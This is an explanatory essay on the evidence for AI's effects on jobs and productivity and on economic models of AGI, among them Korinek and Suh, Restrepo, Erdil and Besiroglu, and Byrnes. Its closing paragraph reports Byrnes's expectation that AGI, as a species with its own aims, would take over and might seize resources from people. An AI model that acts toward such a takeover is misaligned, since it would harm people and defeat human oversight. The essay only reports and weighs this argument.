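France may be seeing something similar. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes an apparent slowdown in young people's employment. It concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, and warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies made for other reasons. Company announcements are therefore weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

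The Canadian evidence gives less support to AI as the cause. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people under 30, but also for people without a bachelor's degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. If AI were causing these differences, growth should have been weaker for graduates, because their jobs tend to be more exposed.

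*The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Study of Living Standards, found that young Canadians' job prospects had worsened markedly since early 2023, but that the decline was concentrated among teenagers. More than a fifth of 15- to 19-year-olds in the labour force were unemployed by mid-2026. Few teenagers do the office work that language models are best at, and Royer and Tapp attribute part of the decline to Canada's slowing economy.

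One Canadian result does resemble ADP's. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations had risen since 2019, because people who were out of work took longer to find a job. Workers in those occupations were not leaving or losing jobs noticeably more often than others. But the rise began in 2019, before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't be responsible for all of it.

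### What firms report

Researchers can also ask employers directly. A team that includes the economists Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives who used it themselves did so for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. (The first version of the paper, from February 2026, put this at "over 80%", and a revision in March raised it.)

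The same executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, on average raising their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cutting employment by 0.7 percent. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. Employees in the same project instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

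Spread over three years, 1.4 percent is nearly 0.5 points a year, well above the equivalent figure in Acemoglu's forecast (about 0.1 points) and within the OECD's range of 0.4 to 0.9. But most of these executives had seen no effect so far, so their prediction is largely a guess about tools and habits their firms didn't yet have.

Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, report on an early 2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees. Two-thirds used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and 31 percent of those users said it had already made them more productive. They make up about a fifth of all the firms surveyed, roughly twice the share that reported any effect in the four-country survey. The questions differed, though, and the reported gains may have been small. The French firms expected bigger productivity gains and moderate job losses over the next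 three years.

In a separate survey of the euro area, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively expected faster employment growth. This is some evidence against large job losses, though growing firms may simply have more money and more reason to try new tools.

### What national productivity figures can show

National figures for labour productivity don't separate AI's effects from those of other changes. American productivity growth has averaged about 2 percent a year, but in a single year it can easily be a percentage point higher or lower. Productivity can rise in a recession because firms lay off their least productive workers, and fall when low-paid industries expand. Spending on data centres also raises GDP, whether or not anyone gets more work done with AI.

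The Danish and American studies allow a rough calculation of how large AI's effect could have been. The 11 Danish occupations account for about 20 percent of the country's working hours. If everyone in them had saved 2.8 percent of their time and used it as productively as the rest, national labour productivity would have risen by:

$$0.20 \times 0.028 \approx 0.0056$$

That is 0.56 percent over two years, or just under 0.3 percentage points a year. Not everyone in these occupations used a chatbot, which lowers the figure, but savings in other occupations would raise it.

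American payroll data give a similar number. Young workers make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups when ChatGPT appeared. Employment of young workers in those groups is 21 points lower, relative to its starting level, than if it had kept pace. If AI caused the whole shortfall and did all of the missing work, and none of the missing workers found other jobs, the country would produce the same output with at most 1.2 percent fewer workers (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21), a productivity gain of about a third of a point a year. The real figure would be lower, because young workers tend to produce less than experienced ones and AI surely didn't cause the whole shortfall.

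An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year would make the economy about 3 percent larger after ten years, more than four times the productivity gain that Acemoglu expects. But it would be very hard to see in figures that move by a percentage point for other reasons. Karger and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on the whole economy remains difficult to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

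One year of American productivity data, good or bad, is poor evidence of whether AI is raising productivity. The case that it is would be much stronger if growth sped up most in the industries and firms that use AI heavily, and if that pattern lasted for several years.

### Solow's paradox and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Businesses had been buying computers for decades by then, but American productivity growth didn't pick up until the second half of the 1990s. Economists call this delay Solow's paradox.

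Part of the explanation is that a new machine is of limited use until a firm changes its working practices. In 2021 Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added that firms spend a lot of effort on training, new procedures and connecting systems, and that national accounts mostly don't count the result as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are making these investments, and too high later, when they benefit from assets the accounts never recorded. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

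In the office with ten employees, for example, one person spends six months of the first year linking a language model to the office's files, writing rules for its use and training colleagues. The office does 5 percent less of its usual work, so its measured productivity falls by 5 percent. In the second year the model halves the time spent on letters, and measured productivity rises to 5.3 percent above its original level, a gain of nearly 11 percent over the first year. Someone who looked only at the first year would conclude that the model had made the office less productive.

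Humlum and Vestergaard think that Denmark may be in the dip of the J-curve. Chatbots had created new tasks for some workers, and about 26 percent of those tasks involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as writing policies for its use or adapting coding assistants to a project. This is the kind of investment the J-curve describes. But another 35 percent involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and many teachers reported having to detect homework written by AI. Unlike training staff, which a firm can finish, this work may never go away, because the firm has to keep checking the output for as long as the model makes mistakes.

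The J-curve can be used to excuse a technology that never raises productivity, because its early statistics would also be flat. The flat figures so far are consistent with either a small eventual effect or a very large one, so the J-curve explanation is useful only if later evidence could count against it.

If AI's productivity gains are only delayed, firms that reorganised early should benefit first. Researchers could test this by comparing firms that had trained their staff and rebuilt their procedures by 2024 with similar firms that hadn't. If the early group still produced no more per hour several years later, delay would be a poor explanation, and a simpler one would be that the tools don't save much time. If firms cut their spending on training and integration and productivity still didn't rise, that would also count against the J-curve. The null results for Danish workplaces don't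 settle this, because they cover only two years and concern jobs and pay, not productivity.

Better models make the test harder to run. A firm that has just reorganised around chatbots may have to reorganise again for agents, and people can always argue that the latest tools are too new to judge. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the years from when a particular firm made its changes and checking whether those changes ever produced gains.

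The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to have made their firms 1.4 percent more productive by early 2029. If most of them still report no effect by then, after three more years of better models, it will be much harder to argue that firms just need more time.

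## Korinek, Suh and Restrepo on an economy where machines can do all work

There are no employment records or trials from an economy with AGI, so economists have to use models to study one. Korinek and Suh built one of the main models, and Restrepo built another. Both assume, without trying to show it, that AI will eventually be able to do all human work.

Both models also rest on the idea that pay depends on scarcity. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, traces this through history. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and population grew until wages only just kept people alive. In the industrial economy, output (Y) depends on technology (A), capital (K) and labour (L):

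$$Y = A\,F(K, L)$$

Firms could build more machines but not more people, so labour became the scarce input. In advanced countries its pay rose about 20-fold along with output. If a new kind of machine (M) can do anything a worker can, the formula becomes:

$$Y = A\,F(K, L + M)$$

Once machines can do all work, an employer who needs more labour can buy a machine instead. Workers are then no scarcer than machines, so they can't earn more than it costs to use a machine for the same work.

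### From easy tasks to hard ones

Korinek and Suh model how an economy might reach the point where machines can do all work. They rank the small tasks that make up each job by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground, for example, is easy for people but needs far more computing than adding up a column of figures. At any given time, only people can do tasks above a certain level of complexity, called the automation frontier. This frontier rises exponentially as computing power grows, at a rate that Korinek and Suh take as given.

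They also assume that tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the main simulations. This means that more output from one task only partly makes up for a shortage of output from another. For example, extra scans can't fully make up for a shortage of nurses.

The results depend mostly on whether there is a maximum complexity for human tasks. Without one, there will always be work that only people can do. If there is a maximum, the frontier eventually passes it, and after that machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh take the possibility of a maximum seriously because the human brain's computational capacity is finite.

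In this model, a new job is just a new combination of old tasks, so if machines can do every small task, they can do each new job as soon as it appears. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for instance, involves deciding what you want, typing it, reading the answer and judging whether it is good enough. People did all of these things before chatbots existed. Within the model, then, the usual reply that technology has always created new jobs does not show that there will be work only people can do.

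### Why wages rise before they collapse

An invented example shows why automation can help workers for a long time and then suddenly hurt them. Suppose making a product requires one unit of work on each of 100 tasks. The economy has 100 workers and 400 machines, and each worker or machine can do one unit of work a day.

With no automation, the workers make one product a day and the machines stand idle. If machines can do 50 of the tasks, the workers do the other 50, with two people on each, and output doubles. The shortage of workers limits production, so employers compete for them and almost all of the gain goes to wages.

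| Tasks machines can do | Products per day | Workers' total pay (in products) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 4 | 4 |
| More than 80 | 5 | 1 |

When machines can do 80 tasks, there are five workers on each remaining task and five machines on each automated one, so workers are no longer scarce relative to machines. If machines can do still more tasks, output stays at five products, because a total of 500 workers and machines share 100 tasks. An extra machine is now as useful as an extra worker, so both earn the same, and the workers get a fifth of output. Everyone still has a job, but pay has fallen back to its level before automation.

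In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks can partly replace one another, so wages peak earlier and fall less abruptly. The threshold is in the same place:

$$\text{share of tasks automated} = \frac{K}{K + L}$$

If investors build another 500 machines, the threshold in the example rises from 80 to 90 percent. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which spreads existing machines over more tasks, and investment, which adds machines. Wages fall when automation gets too far ahead of investment.

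### Four scenarios, and two figures worth checking

Korinek and Suh simulate four economies. One has no AGI, two have it, and in the fourth AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks.

| Scenario | Tasks only people can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Fall by 1% a year, never reach zero | Grows about 2% a year | Rise about as fast as output |
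| AGI in 20 years | None after year 20 | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | None after year 5 | Same growth, sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Fall fast, then slowly | Grows more slowly after the burst | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Korinek and Suh took the 20 and 5 years not from their own forecasts but from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

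The growth rate of 18 percent is in the paper, and it comes from a short formula:

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.04 - 0.10}{2} = 0.18$$

The 0.50 is the yearly output from each extra unit of capital. The model subtracts 4 percent for people's impatience and 10 percent for wear, then divides by two because people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With the paper's starting values, an extra unit of capital yields about 16 percent a year before AGI, because more machines are of limited use without more workers. After AGI, machines can also do the workers' jobs, so the yield rises to 50 percent and stays there no matter how many machines people build.

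Growth of 18 percent a year requires households to save 56 percent of output, according to the paper's formula. If they saved 40 percent, growth would be 10 percent a year. If they saved 20 percent, growth would eventually stop, because new investment would only replace machines that wore out. The 18 percent depends heavily on the assumed return and on very high saving, so it is best read as an illustration of how much faster an economy could grow.

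The 85 percent fall in wages is also in the paper, but Cunningham mistakenly lists it under the 20-year AGI scenario. It comes from a separate illustration with an elasticity of only 0.2 and a fixed stock of capital ten times as large as the labour supply. In that illustration, wages rise to nearly seven times what they would be without automation, then fall back to that level. In the AGI scenarios, the paper's parameters imply that wages fall 64 percent, from about 1.40 to 0.50, which would still be disastrous for people who live on wages.

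### What could keep wages up

Even without AGI, wages can collapse if automation is too fast. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages keep growing as long as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 18 percent a year, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by 9 percent a year. Under business as usual it shrinks by 1 percent a year, so wages would grow faster if automation sped up, until the rate reached 9 percent.

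A government could in principle limit automation to the rate that is best for wages. Korinek and Suh simulate this for the 20-year scenario, with limits starting in year 14. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually reaches almost all of what the economy could have produced.

A fixed resource, such as land or minerals, makes things worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh give one a 10 percent share of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour loses its scarcity after 25. The resource limits how much capital is worth building, so investment eventually fails to keep up with automation.

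Automating research has the opposite effect. In the main model, technology improves only through automation, so wages stay at their lowest level after they collapse. If machines also do research, technology improves faster and faster, and wages rise with it. Technology would have to become 2.8 times as productive to return wages to their starting level, which would take about 52 years at 2 percent growth a year and 11 years at 10 percent. Korinek and Suh think AI will probably speed up research a lot and that fixed resources will eventually slow growth again. They don't combine the two effects in one model, so they don't show which would matter more to someone working during the transition.

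### Restrepo's economy of computing power

Restrepo considers the very long run, when AGI exists and computing power is abundant. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with work in food, energy, logistics and science. Other work is *supplementary*, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it, and his examples include hospitality, design, customer support and the work of academic economists.

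If people alone did some type of bottleneck work, its price would rise until automating it became profitable. Computers therefore end up doing all types of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Supplementary work may stay with people if the computing power needed to replace them is more useful elsewhere.

At that point, what a worker adds is the computing power they save. If it takes ten units of computing to replace an accountant, employing one frees ten units for something else. Output becomes a simple sum:

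$$Y = A \times (Q + \text{computing needed to replace all workers})$$

Here output is linear in the economy's computing power, Q, with each unit adding the same amount, A. A worker's wage is A times the computing power needed to replace them at the most demanding work they do. People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than this, because at a higher wage employers would switch to computers.

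Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a million workers and that replacing each one would take ten units of computing. One unit produces $8,000 a year, so each worker earns $80,000.

| Computing power (million units) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $160 billion | $80 billion | 50% |
| 100 | $880 billion | $80 billion | 9% |
| 1,000 | $8,080 billion | $80 billion | 1% |

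Output grows 50-fold from the first row to the last, but wages don't change, so the labour share tends to zero.

This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and a human brain 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, so all the computers together would equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, used other estimates and concluded that the hardware of 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The figures differ at least a thousandfold, so they are little help in predicting when the labour share would fall. But on any of these estimates, if AGI software had appeared in 2023, there would have been far too few computers to replace most people.

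AGI's effect on wages also depends on what limits automation. If computing power is the constraint, firms automate tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition, though some workers' pay falls for a time. If computers are plentiful and software is the constraint, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay. Workers whose last remaining task becomes automatable face the greatest danger, because they have no other task to move to.

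Restrepo also considers computers that do science. If ideas get harder to find at the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite for the American economy, and computing power grows by 30 percent a year, Restrepo's formula gives output growth of about 40 percent a year. Wages would grow by nearly 10 percent a year, because better technology makes everyone's work more valuable, but labour's share of income would still shrink towards zero.

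### Whether workers end up poorer

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI can't be lower than before it, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. The argument is that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving there would increase the economy's output, but competitive markets already produce as much as possible.

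The models differ because they start from different economies. Restrepo's has no computers, and workers produce everything with their own skills. In Korinek and Suh's, machines already do about 61 percent of tasks, and workers earn nearly three times what they would without machines. People who left for an AGI-free zone would have to take machines with them, but the machines' owners could earn more by using them elsewhere.

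In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. Restrepo's result therefore holds there too, and the two models don't really conflict. Most people today work with buildings and equipment that somebody else owns, so Korinek and Suh's comparison is closer to what a worker would want to know.

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if land or energy is scarce, since the AGI-free zone would have to compete for it. He replies that the total of wages and income from land would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, so a farmer who rents land has less protection than one who owns it.

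Ownership matters just as much for the rest of the economy. Korinek and Suh's main model has a single representative household that owns all the capital, so falling wages don't make anyone poor. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, but doesn't model the politics of either. Both models assume that everyone works for whatever the market pays, even if it isn't enough to live on.

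Physical work gets little attention. Korinek and Suh's main model is about cognitive tasks, although they argue that computing power also limits the automation of physical ones. Restrepo's definition of AGI includes physical work. Korinek assumes that robots will be able to do all physical work soon after AGI, but expects this to take more than five years if AGI comes quickly. If office work were automated first and manual work much later, the result might resemble the burst of automation, with years of low wages before a recovery.

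Some people may also prefer to have a human do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible. Restrepo thinks that enough computing power could outweigh the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for priests.

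Most of these models treat AGI as a kind of capital, which the AI researcher Steven Byrnes considers a mistake. They also project decades ahead, whereas Korinek and colleagues have since modelled the years up to 2030.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30 percent above its previous peak. They give three reasons why AI that can replace workers might cause it.

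Research and production could speed each other up. In standard growth theory, doubling all the workers and machines roughly doubles output, and a new idea raises output further because everyone can use it at once. Population growth normally limits this process by limiting the number of researchers, but an economy with AGI could use extra output to build more machines that do research. Although ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating if doubling all workers and machines raised output by about 60 percent or more.

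Restrepo's model has no such explosion because he takes the growth of computing power as given. If people can spend extra output on building computers faster, the feedback returns. This assumption seems more realistic, at least until chip factories or power stations can't keep up with demand.

Another reason does not depend on new ideas. Using an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of a digital worker at about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output could grow by 30 percent a year. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, so a tenfold difference would take a little over eight years to disappear. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost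 of robots, which could be large.

The last reason is a one-off jump in output from automating most tasks in a short time. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that machines do their share of tasks in almost unlimited quantities, and that everyone moves to the remaining share, *f*. With an elasticity of substitution σ, output rises by a factor of:

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If people keep 10 percent of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. At 30 percent growth a year, that rise would take about 17 years. If it took 50 years, growth would be less than 10 percent a year.

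Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines several of these forces in one model. In it, investment pays for chips and research, which increase the computing power available for AI. Training larger models lets AI do more kinds of task, and running more copies adds digital workers. Both raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing.

In the model, expanding quickly costs more per machine, which slows growth somewhat. AI doesn't improve technology outside its own hardware and software, so growth reaches 30 percent through building digital workers and the capital they use. Cunningham quotes results that include growth above 20 percent when AI does only 30 percent of tasks, and growth of 12 percent when it does 40 percent, so the results clearly depend on the model's settings.

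GATE assumes that enough computing will eventually automate every task, so it isn't evidence that AGI will arrive. Its optional setting for uncertainty only makes investors unsure of this. Its investment decisions also come from an imaginary planner who maximises everyone's welfare. According to Cunningham's summary, this planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, far more than any real government or market did. The model shows what might be possible if the world invested on that scale, so it should probably be read as an upper estimate of near-term growth.

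### The objection from bottlenecks

Most objections to explosive growth are that the economy needs something it can't quickly get more of. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that growth will eventually meet such limits, but doubt that this would happen early enough to prevent it from becoming explosive. Sunlight supplies about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and only 1.5 percent of habitable land is built up. Factories and power stations take time to build, but China's economy has grown by about 10 percent a year for long periods and by about 15 percent in single years.

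These replies are more convincing against permanent limits than against delays. Sunlight can't supply the power until somebody has built the solar farms and the grid, and growing three times as fast as China did would be unprecedented. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that AI could help with the construction.

Another objection is that some work will stay with people because AI can't do it, the law forbids AI from doing it, or customers want a human. The formula for the one-off jump shows how much this would matter. The table gives the multiple by which output could rise.

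| Share of tasks people keep | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.33 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54 | 89 | 400 |
| 10% | 22 | 32 | 100 |
| 25% | 6 | 8 | 16 |

Growth of 30 percent a year multiplies output by about 14 in a decade. If people keep a quarter of all tasks, the one-off jump in output reaches that size only at the highest elasticity in the table. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a share of a quarter and an elasticity of a third pessimistic. They think people would insist on a human for only 5 to 10 percent of tasks, and they cite elasticity estimates of 0.45 to 0.87.

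Those estimates measure past substitution between capital and labour, which may be a poor guide to substitution between tasks when machines do nearly everything. Demirer and colleagues used an elasticity of 0.25 for the stages of software development. With that value and 10 percent of tasks left to people, output would still rise 22-fold despite the bottleneck, though whether that growth is explosive depends on how fast it happens.

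The same formula gives the highest wage workers could earn in Korinek and Suh's model, relative to their wage without machines. If people keep 10 percent of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, wages could in principle rise 100-fold too. The bottlenecks that would limit growth would therefore also keep wages high. Removing the last bottleneck would allow the fastest growth, but wages would fall back to their lowest level.

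Slow automation could also prevent an explosion. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, yearly growth would average about 12 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation could take that long, and note that the last tasks automated add the most to output, so growth would be concentrated near the end. They also think regulation is unlikely to hold for decades, and cite England's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded until its repeal in the 1840s. An export ban is a weak comparison, though, because a country can limit AI at home by regulating its own hospitals and courts.

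They conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth is about as likely as not. That seems reasonable for a whole century. Their conclusion gives much less support to GATE's figure of 30 percent growth by 2035, which also depends on AI advancing very soon and investors paying for it.

### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose that the economy will be limited by how much of AI's output people can trust. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. Eventually, AI can do far more than anyone can afford to check.

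They argue that this explains which AI products caught on first. People can judge a chatbot's answer, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. Judging a month of an agent's work on a company's accounts takes far longer, and some mistakes won't show up for years.

The greatest danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm that uses AI for these tasks anyway saves money at once, while customers or the public may be harmed by hidden errors. Competitors then feel pressure to do the same. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output grows rapidly but much of it isn't what people wanted. GDP could then grow explosively without making anyone much better off.

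The number of people who can check AI's work may also shrink. Experts usually learn by doing routine work as juniors, so firms that automate this work train fewer experts. Experts also help AI replace them when they turn their knowledge into training data. Young people's employment has fallen in American jobs exposed to AI, which is consistent with firms training fewer experts, although AI probably explains only part of the fall.

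Catalini and colleagues argue that AI systems checking each other's work may approve mistakes, because they tend to share blind spots. The software company that doubled its pull requests is a partial counterexample, since AI came to review most of the code there without a rise in reverted changes. But software is unusually easy to check because developers can run a program and see whether it works, and there is no equivalent test for a business strategy or a legal settlement.

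Catalini and colleagues' argument is strongest for AI that does most work well but makes mistakes that are hard to spot. AGI as Korinek and Suh define it could also check work at least as well as people, so human checking would remain a bottleneck only if people chose not to rely on AGI's checks. They might have good reasons, such as wanting a person to be legally responsible or doubting that the system shared their aims. In Korinek and Suh's model, checking would then be a task that only people do, and enough of it could keep wages high. Most of the benefit would go to people with the experience to check well, and a graduate who never got a first job would have no way to get that experience.

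## Steven Byrnes's argument that general intelligence is not another tool

Korinek, Suh and Restrepo assume that AGI exists and work out what follows. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, thinks many economists never get that far, because their training makes it hard for them to picture AGI at all. He set this out in August 2025 in *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025), a post written for social media. (He later said that "worse" would have been a better word than "dumber".)

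Byrnes defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. He says this doesn't exist yet, and that a 2025 language model would fail if asked to start a company and run it for years. But human brains can do it without magic, so he sees the failure as a limit of those models, not of AI in general.

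Byrnes criticises other groups as well as economists. He says that people who study the automation of labour expect AGI to bring more of the same kind of automation, many AI researchers expect it to be like the language models of 2025, and military people expect another weapon.

### Labour and capital

AGI isn't a person, so economists tend to count it as capital, like machines and buildings. Byrnes objects that calling it capital leads people to make other assumptions about it, such as that it needs somebody to operate it and won't look for better ways to spend its time.

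These assumptions mostly hold for current tools. In the ten-person office, somebody has to notice that letters take too long, choose a language model, connect it to the files and train the staff. An experienced office manager would do all of that without being told. If AGI could do the same, it would do much of the work of adopting AI, and slow adoption would be a weaker reason for a low forecast.

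Byrnes gives Acemoglu's paper as an example of the blind spot. He says it assumes that AI won't go far beyond today's language models within ten years, although such models didn't exist ten years earlier. He doesn't mind the assumption, but thinks a paper that depends on it should state it in the first sentence. That was a fair criticism of the paper, but it no longer applies to Acemoglu, who now discusses AGI openly. In October 2026 he asked publicly whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", in an exchange collected in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. He has considered much more powerful AI and doubts that the labs are building it.

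Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, partly agree with Byrnes. They observe that macroeconomic models typically treat AI as just another form of capital and therefore predict slow change. But they fault forecasts that assume the whole economy can advance as fast as computing, because factories and workers can't multiply as fast as software can.

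### Population growth and product growth

Byrnes next argues that economists expect markets to reach equilibrium, and that the market for AGI wouldn't. He had made this argument in more detail that January in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Byrnes, 2025), using two regularities from economic history.

When the population grew, wages may have dipped for a while, but people found new things to do and labour kept its value. Economists use the term "lump-of-labour fallacy" for the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work. When demand for a manufactured product grew, its price may have risen for a while, but manufacturers then expanded production and found cheaper methods, so the price often ended up lower than before.

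AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product. The history of population growth suggests that it would stay expensive because there would always be more for it to do, but the history of manufacturing suggests that it would become cheap.

A made-up market shows how the two interact. Suppose a digital worker is the computing power, electricity and robotics needed to do one person's job, rented by the hour. At a price of *p* dollars an hour, employers want 400/*p* million digital workers and suppliers offer *p* million. Supply equals demand at $20 an hour, with 20 million digital workers in use.

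| Change from the starting point | Digital workers (millions) | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $20 |
| Employers want 4 times as many at any price | 40 | $40 |
| Suppliers offer 4 times as many at any price | 40 | $10 |
| Both of these | 80 | $20 |
| Employers want 4 times as many, suppliers offer 16 times as many | 160 | $10 |

New uses for AGI raise its price and new factories lower it, so the price depends on whether the uses or the factories grow faster. The number of digital workers rises either way. As in Korinek's argument about scarcity, a person can't earn more than that price for the same work.

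In an ordinary market this process stops. In Byrnes's example, if demand for socks quadrupled overnight, they would be expensive until manufacturers had built more factories, and then the price would return to roughly normal. Making more socks doesn't create more demand for socks. Labour is limited in a different way, because high wages can't produce an adult worker in less than about two decades.

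AGI would have neither brake. A high price would pay for more chips and robots, and the additional digital workers could start businesses that need even more digital workers. If supply and demand in the made-up market both quadrupled every year, the price would stay at $20, but the number of digital workers would grow from 20 million to 1.28 billion in three years.

Byrnes concludes that the world economy would grow by far more than 100 percent a year. He calls this a trilemma because it contradicts a third regularity, that economies never grow that fast. He cites two precedents: humanity, which grew from a few thousand individuals to 8 billion, and cyanobacteria, which use sunlight and common materials to copy themselves and can double in a day.

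Some commenters replied that a market can be in equilibrium at every moment while the equilibrium moves, and that economists often study growing economies. They are right, and every row of the table is an equilibrium in that sense. Byrnes answered that he meant a process that comes to rest, so this part of the dispute is mostly about the meaning of "equilibrium".

Another objection is that new people add demand because they need food and houses, whereas AGI needs neither. Byrnes replies that AGI could spend money on ambitious projects, much as Jeff Bezos puts about $2 billion a year into rockets. A commenter answered that if people own the AGI, its spending still has to satisfy them or make them money. That seems to be a real difference from past population growth. It doesn't stop demand for AGI from growing, but it makes population history a weaker guide to how quickly it would grow.

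Shortages of chips or electricity could limit supply. Byrnes thinks AGI would design its way around any shortage, since brains run on sugar, water and oxygen and so need no rare ingredient. This is a good reason to think growth could continue, but it doesn't show how fast. One commenter pointed out that a redesign involves many steps that must happen in sequence.

The two regularities also conflict less in the long run than Byrnes's trilemma suggests. If factories could make any number of digital workers at the same cost each, competition would bring the price down to that cost however much demand grew. There would be ever more work for AGI to do, as there was for a growing population, but its labor would be cheap, like a mass-produced good. Byrnes guesses that AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run.

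This would lower wages even with no shortage of work. One commenter imagines an economy with 100 AI systems for every person, where the unemployment rate is 1 percent because all the AI systems have jobs and none of the people do. Byrnes agrees that people probably wouldn't keep a well-paid niche. Another commenter notes that whether people could live on $0.10 an hour depends on prices. Goods made by AI might be almost free, while housing could stay expensive.

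### GDP and gains from trade

Byrnes's third complaint is that economists use GDP growth as a stand-in for how much the world changes. To calculate real GDP, statisticians weight each product by its share of spending, so a product can become hugely more plentiful without adding much. Suppose AI multiplies the output of some product by ten in a year, but its price falls so far that people still spend only 1 percent of their money on it. The contribution to real GDP is then about 2.3 percent:

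$$10^{0.01} \approx 1.023$$

If regulation keeps housing and medicine scarce, most spending will go to them, and GDP may look ordinary while much else changes. This problem is smaller for current tools, because most of what people buy changes little from year to year. The economist Phil Trammell goes further in an interview with Epoch AI, saying that "real GDP is not a quantity" because new goods keep appearing.

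A commenter replied that GDP already misses things like Wikipedia and housework, but that it would register AGI if AGI transformed many industries. That is probably true, and Byrnes's own forecast requires it, since growth of more than 100 percent a year should show up in GDP. But he also thinks the world could change beyond recognition while GDP barely moves, in which case low growth would not count against him. He can hold both views, because he expects the first outcome and only considers the second possible, but together they make his forecast hard to test with GDP alone.

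His last point is about trade. Economics courses teach that two parties gain when each does what it is relatively best at and they trade, even if one of them is better at everything. For example, suppose that in a day a person can write one report or cook five meals, and an AGI can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals. For each meal the AGI cooks, it writes one fewer report. If it trades two reports for the person's five meals, it ends up with three more reports than if it had cooked those meals itself, and the person gets two reports instead of the one they could have written. On similar grounds, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that in the simplest models wages would rise after machines can do everything people can, just as Italians earn more than they would if they were alone in the world.

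Byrnes accepts that trade is better than isolation. But for a party that is strong enough, "killing people and taking their stuff" can be better than either, as the history of colonialism shows. Economists can ignore this possibility when they study tools such as injection-moulding machines, but Byrnes describes AGI as a new intelligent species with aims of its own. He expects it to take over, which would make most of the discussion about wages irrelevant.

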